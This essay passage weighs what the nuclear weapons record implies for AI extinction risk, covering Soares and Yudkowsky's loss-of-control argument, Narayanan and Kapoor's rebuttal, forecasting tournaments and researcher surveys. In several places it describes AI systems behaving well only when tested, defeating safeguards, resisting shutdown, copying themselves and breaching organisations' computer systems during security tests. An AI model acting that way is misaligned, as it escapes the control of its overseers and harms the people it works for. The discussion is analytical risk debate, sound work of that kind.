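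Everyone could see the danger of nuclear weapons from August 1945. No AI disaster has given governments a comparable demonstration, so any action they take must rest on arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor expect smaller failures to provide the warning. They say organisations will not let a system make important decisions until it has proved reliable at less important ones. In their view, a robot that ignored traffic laws because someone told it to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" would soon be sent back for repair. This argument works well for systems that fail openly, but less well for a system that behaves properly because it can tell it is being tested.

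People who built nuclear weapons could also make very large mistakes and try again. In 1954, American scientists expected a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. Nielsen (2026) points out in *Which Future?* that the excess alone was about 600 times the Hiroshima explosion. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation, but the designers survived to correct their theory. Software developers usually have even more room for error because they can withdraw a faulty product within hours. It is unclear whether lessons from systems that people can switch off will hold for a system that can stop people from switching it off.

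### A technology that pursues goals

The nuclear near misses involved accidental faults, not deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards. Several independent barriers will rarely all fail at once by chance, but an intelligent opponent would look for a time when all of them were weak. The doom argument about AI depends on systems becoming opponents of this kind. Nuclear warheads cannot plan, so if AI systems can become such opponents, this is the most important difference between the two technologies.

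Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and does not imply a wish to dominate. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks AI could kill people without such a wish. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), he says that companies grow AI systems instead of crafting them. Developers write the code that adjusts a model to its training data, but they don't choose the drives that result and have little ability to correct them. He argues that a very capable system that used the world's resources for its own ends would kill people as a side effect, and that building one soon with present methods "would be a death sentence".

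Soares's main analogy is with human evolution. Our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to eat well when such food was scarce, but the same taste made people ill once they were capable enough to invent fast food. Soares argues that a model that is helpful in training might similarly have drives that only happen to produce helpfulness at its present level of ability. He says its good behaviour is not evidence either way, because we would see it whether or not the model's drives were the right ones.

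This has the same structure as the argument about transition risk, but Soares takes it too far. He thinks cases where models misbehave, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions, support his theory. If so, finding fewer of those cases than his theory predicts must count against it, so good behaviour cannot be entirely neutral. It may still be weak evidence about systems much more capable than those people have observed.

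Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI as an engineering problem, which developers can address by examining a model's internals, using other AI systems to detect deception, and adding further safeguards. They also expect people to remain in control of important decisions. Soares thinks these methods will fail once a system is capable enough to get past them. Neither position rests on nuclear history, and more decades without nuclear war would not narrow the disagreement.

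Soares and his co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, do find a reason for hope in the absence of nuclear war. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). But many people also expected a nuclear war, and it was avoided in part because leaders understood that they would suffer in it themselves and worked to prevent it. In Bateman and Soares (2025), *Will AI Kill Us All?*, Soares calls on the United States, China and other countries to act together to stop superintelligence. This is more hopeful than Yudkowsky was in April 2022, when he announced, supposedly as an April Fool's joke, that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

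The competence version of the argument is ambiguous about what governments have been good at. Since 1945, they have succeeded in not using nuclear weapons. The equivalent success with AI would be not building the most dangerous systems, or not switching them on. But people who cite the record to reassure others usually assume that companies will build and use such systems, and that this will go well. The nuclear record is better evidence that governments can hold back from something they recognise as disastrous than that they can operate it safely.

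Pinker fears that the warnings themselves do harm. In a passage that *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes and disputes, he complains of a "drumbeat of doom". He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most of the people who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that they should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they loved. The survey does not show that the warnings caused these views. Even if it did, that would be a reason to warn people carefully, and would not make a catastrophe any less likely.

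### How forecasters use the record

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. They could base their nuclear forecasts on a historical record. Most who gave a base rate for nuclear catastrophe put it at zero, because the bombings of 1945 did not reach the threshold of killing a tenth of humanity. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years, and some excluded the Second World War as exceptional. One team found that such choices could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more. Some forecasters also multiplied the number of near misses by a probability of escalation, and one team called the resulting adjustments "very subjective".

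The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. For nuclear weapons, catastrophe means the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Human extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Experts gave higher figures than superforecasters throughout, but both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The superforecasters' nuclear figures imply that fewer than one nuclear catastrophe in fifty would lead to extinction. So a forecaster could accept every reassuring inference from the nuclear record and still worry more about extinction from AI, because the record concerns how often nuclear wars start, and the two risks differ mostly in how likely a catastrophe is to end in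 extinction.

The institute found more disagreement about AI than about nuclear weapons. The middle half of the AI experts' forecasts for extinction ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others.

A 2024 follow-up study by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people from opposite ends of this disagreement. The median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent in the concerned group and 0.12 percent in the sceptical one. The researchers asked them to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their views. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point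 of the gap between them. The two groups were fairly close on the chance of AI severely harming humanity within the next thousand years, at 40 and 30 percent, so much of the dispute was about how quickly the world can change. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the disagreements came from differences of worldview that go beyond AI, as we would expect if the participants had started from different reference classes.

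Larger surveys have not resolved this. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5 percent. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, the median was 10 percent, although this narrower event can't be more likely. Different respondents answered each version, but the result suggests many had no settled estimate. Critics also argue that researchers who worry about AI were more likely to reply.

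Forecasters' accuracy on AI progress doesn't settle whom to trust on AI risk, because someone can be right that AI will advance quickly and wrong that it will be dangerous. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6 percent. AI reached it in July 2025, which favours the experts by nearly four to one on the speed of progress.

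Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that scoring could ever reveal who overestimates rare disasters. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never forecasts less than 1 percent. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster scored higher on the logarithmic rule. About 100,000 would be enough if both forecast the same events, and about 1,100 if all the true probabilities were below 1 percent. But nobody has a record of even 1,100 forecasts of comparable disasters, so their conclusion holds for AI.

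### AI's own near misses

AI has begun to accumulate incidents of its own. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. This could be evidence that the safeguards work, since the companies found the intrusions and made them public, and no catastrophe followed. It could also be evidence that several leading developers failed to contain their systems within a short period, at a stage when containment should have been comparatively easy. As with the nuclear alarms, counting incidents can't distinguish luck from effective safeguards. The absence of a catastrophe is even less informative here, because these models probably could not have caused one even if every barrier had failed. It would be more useful to know whether stronger models cross such boundaries less often in similar tests, and whether people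 stop them sooner.
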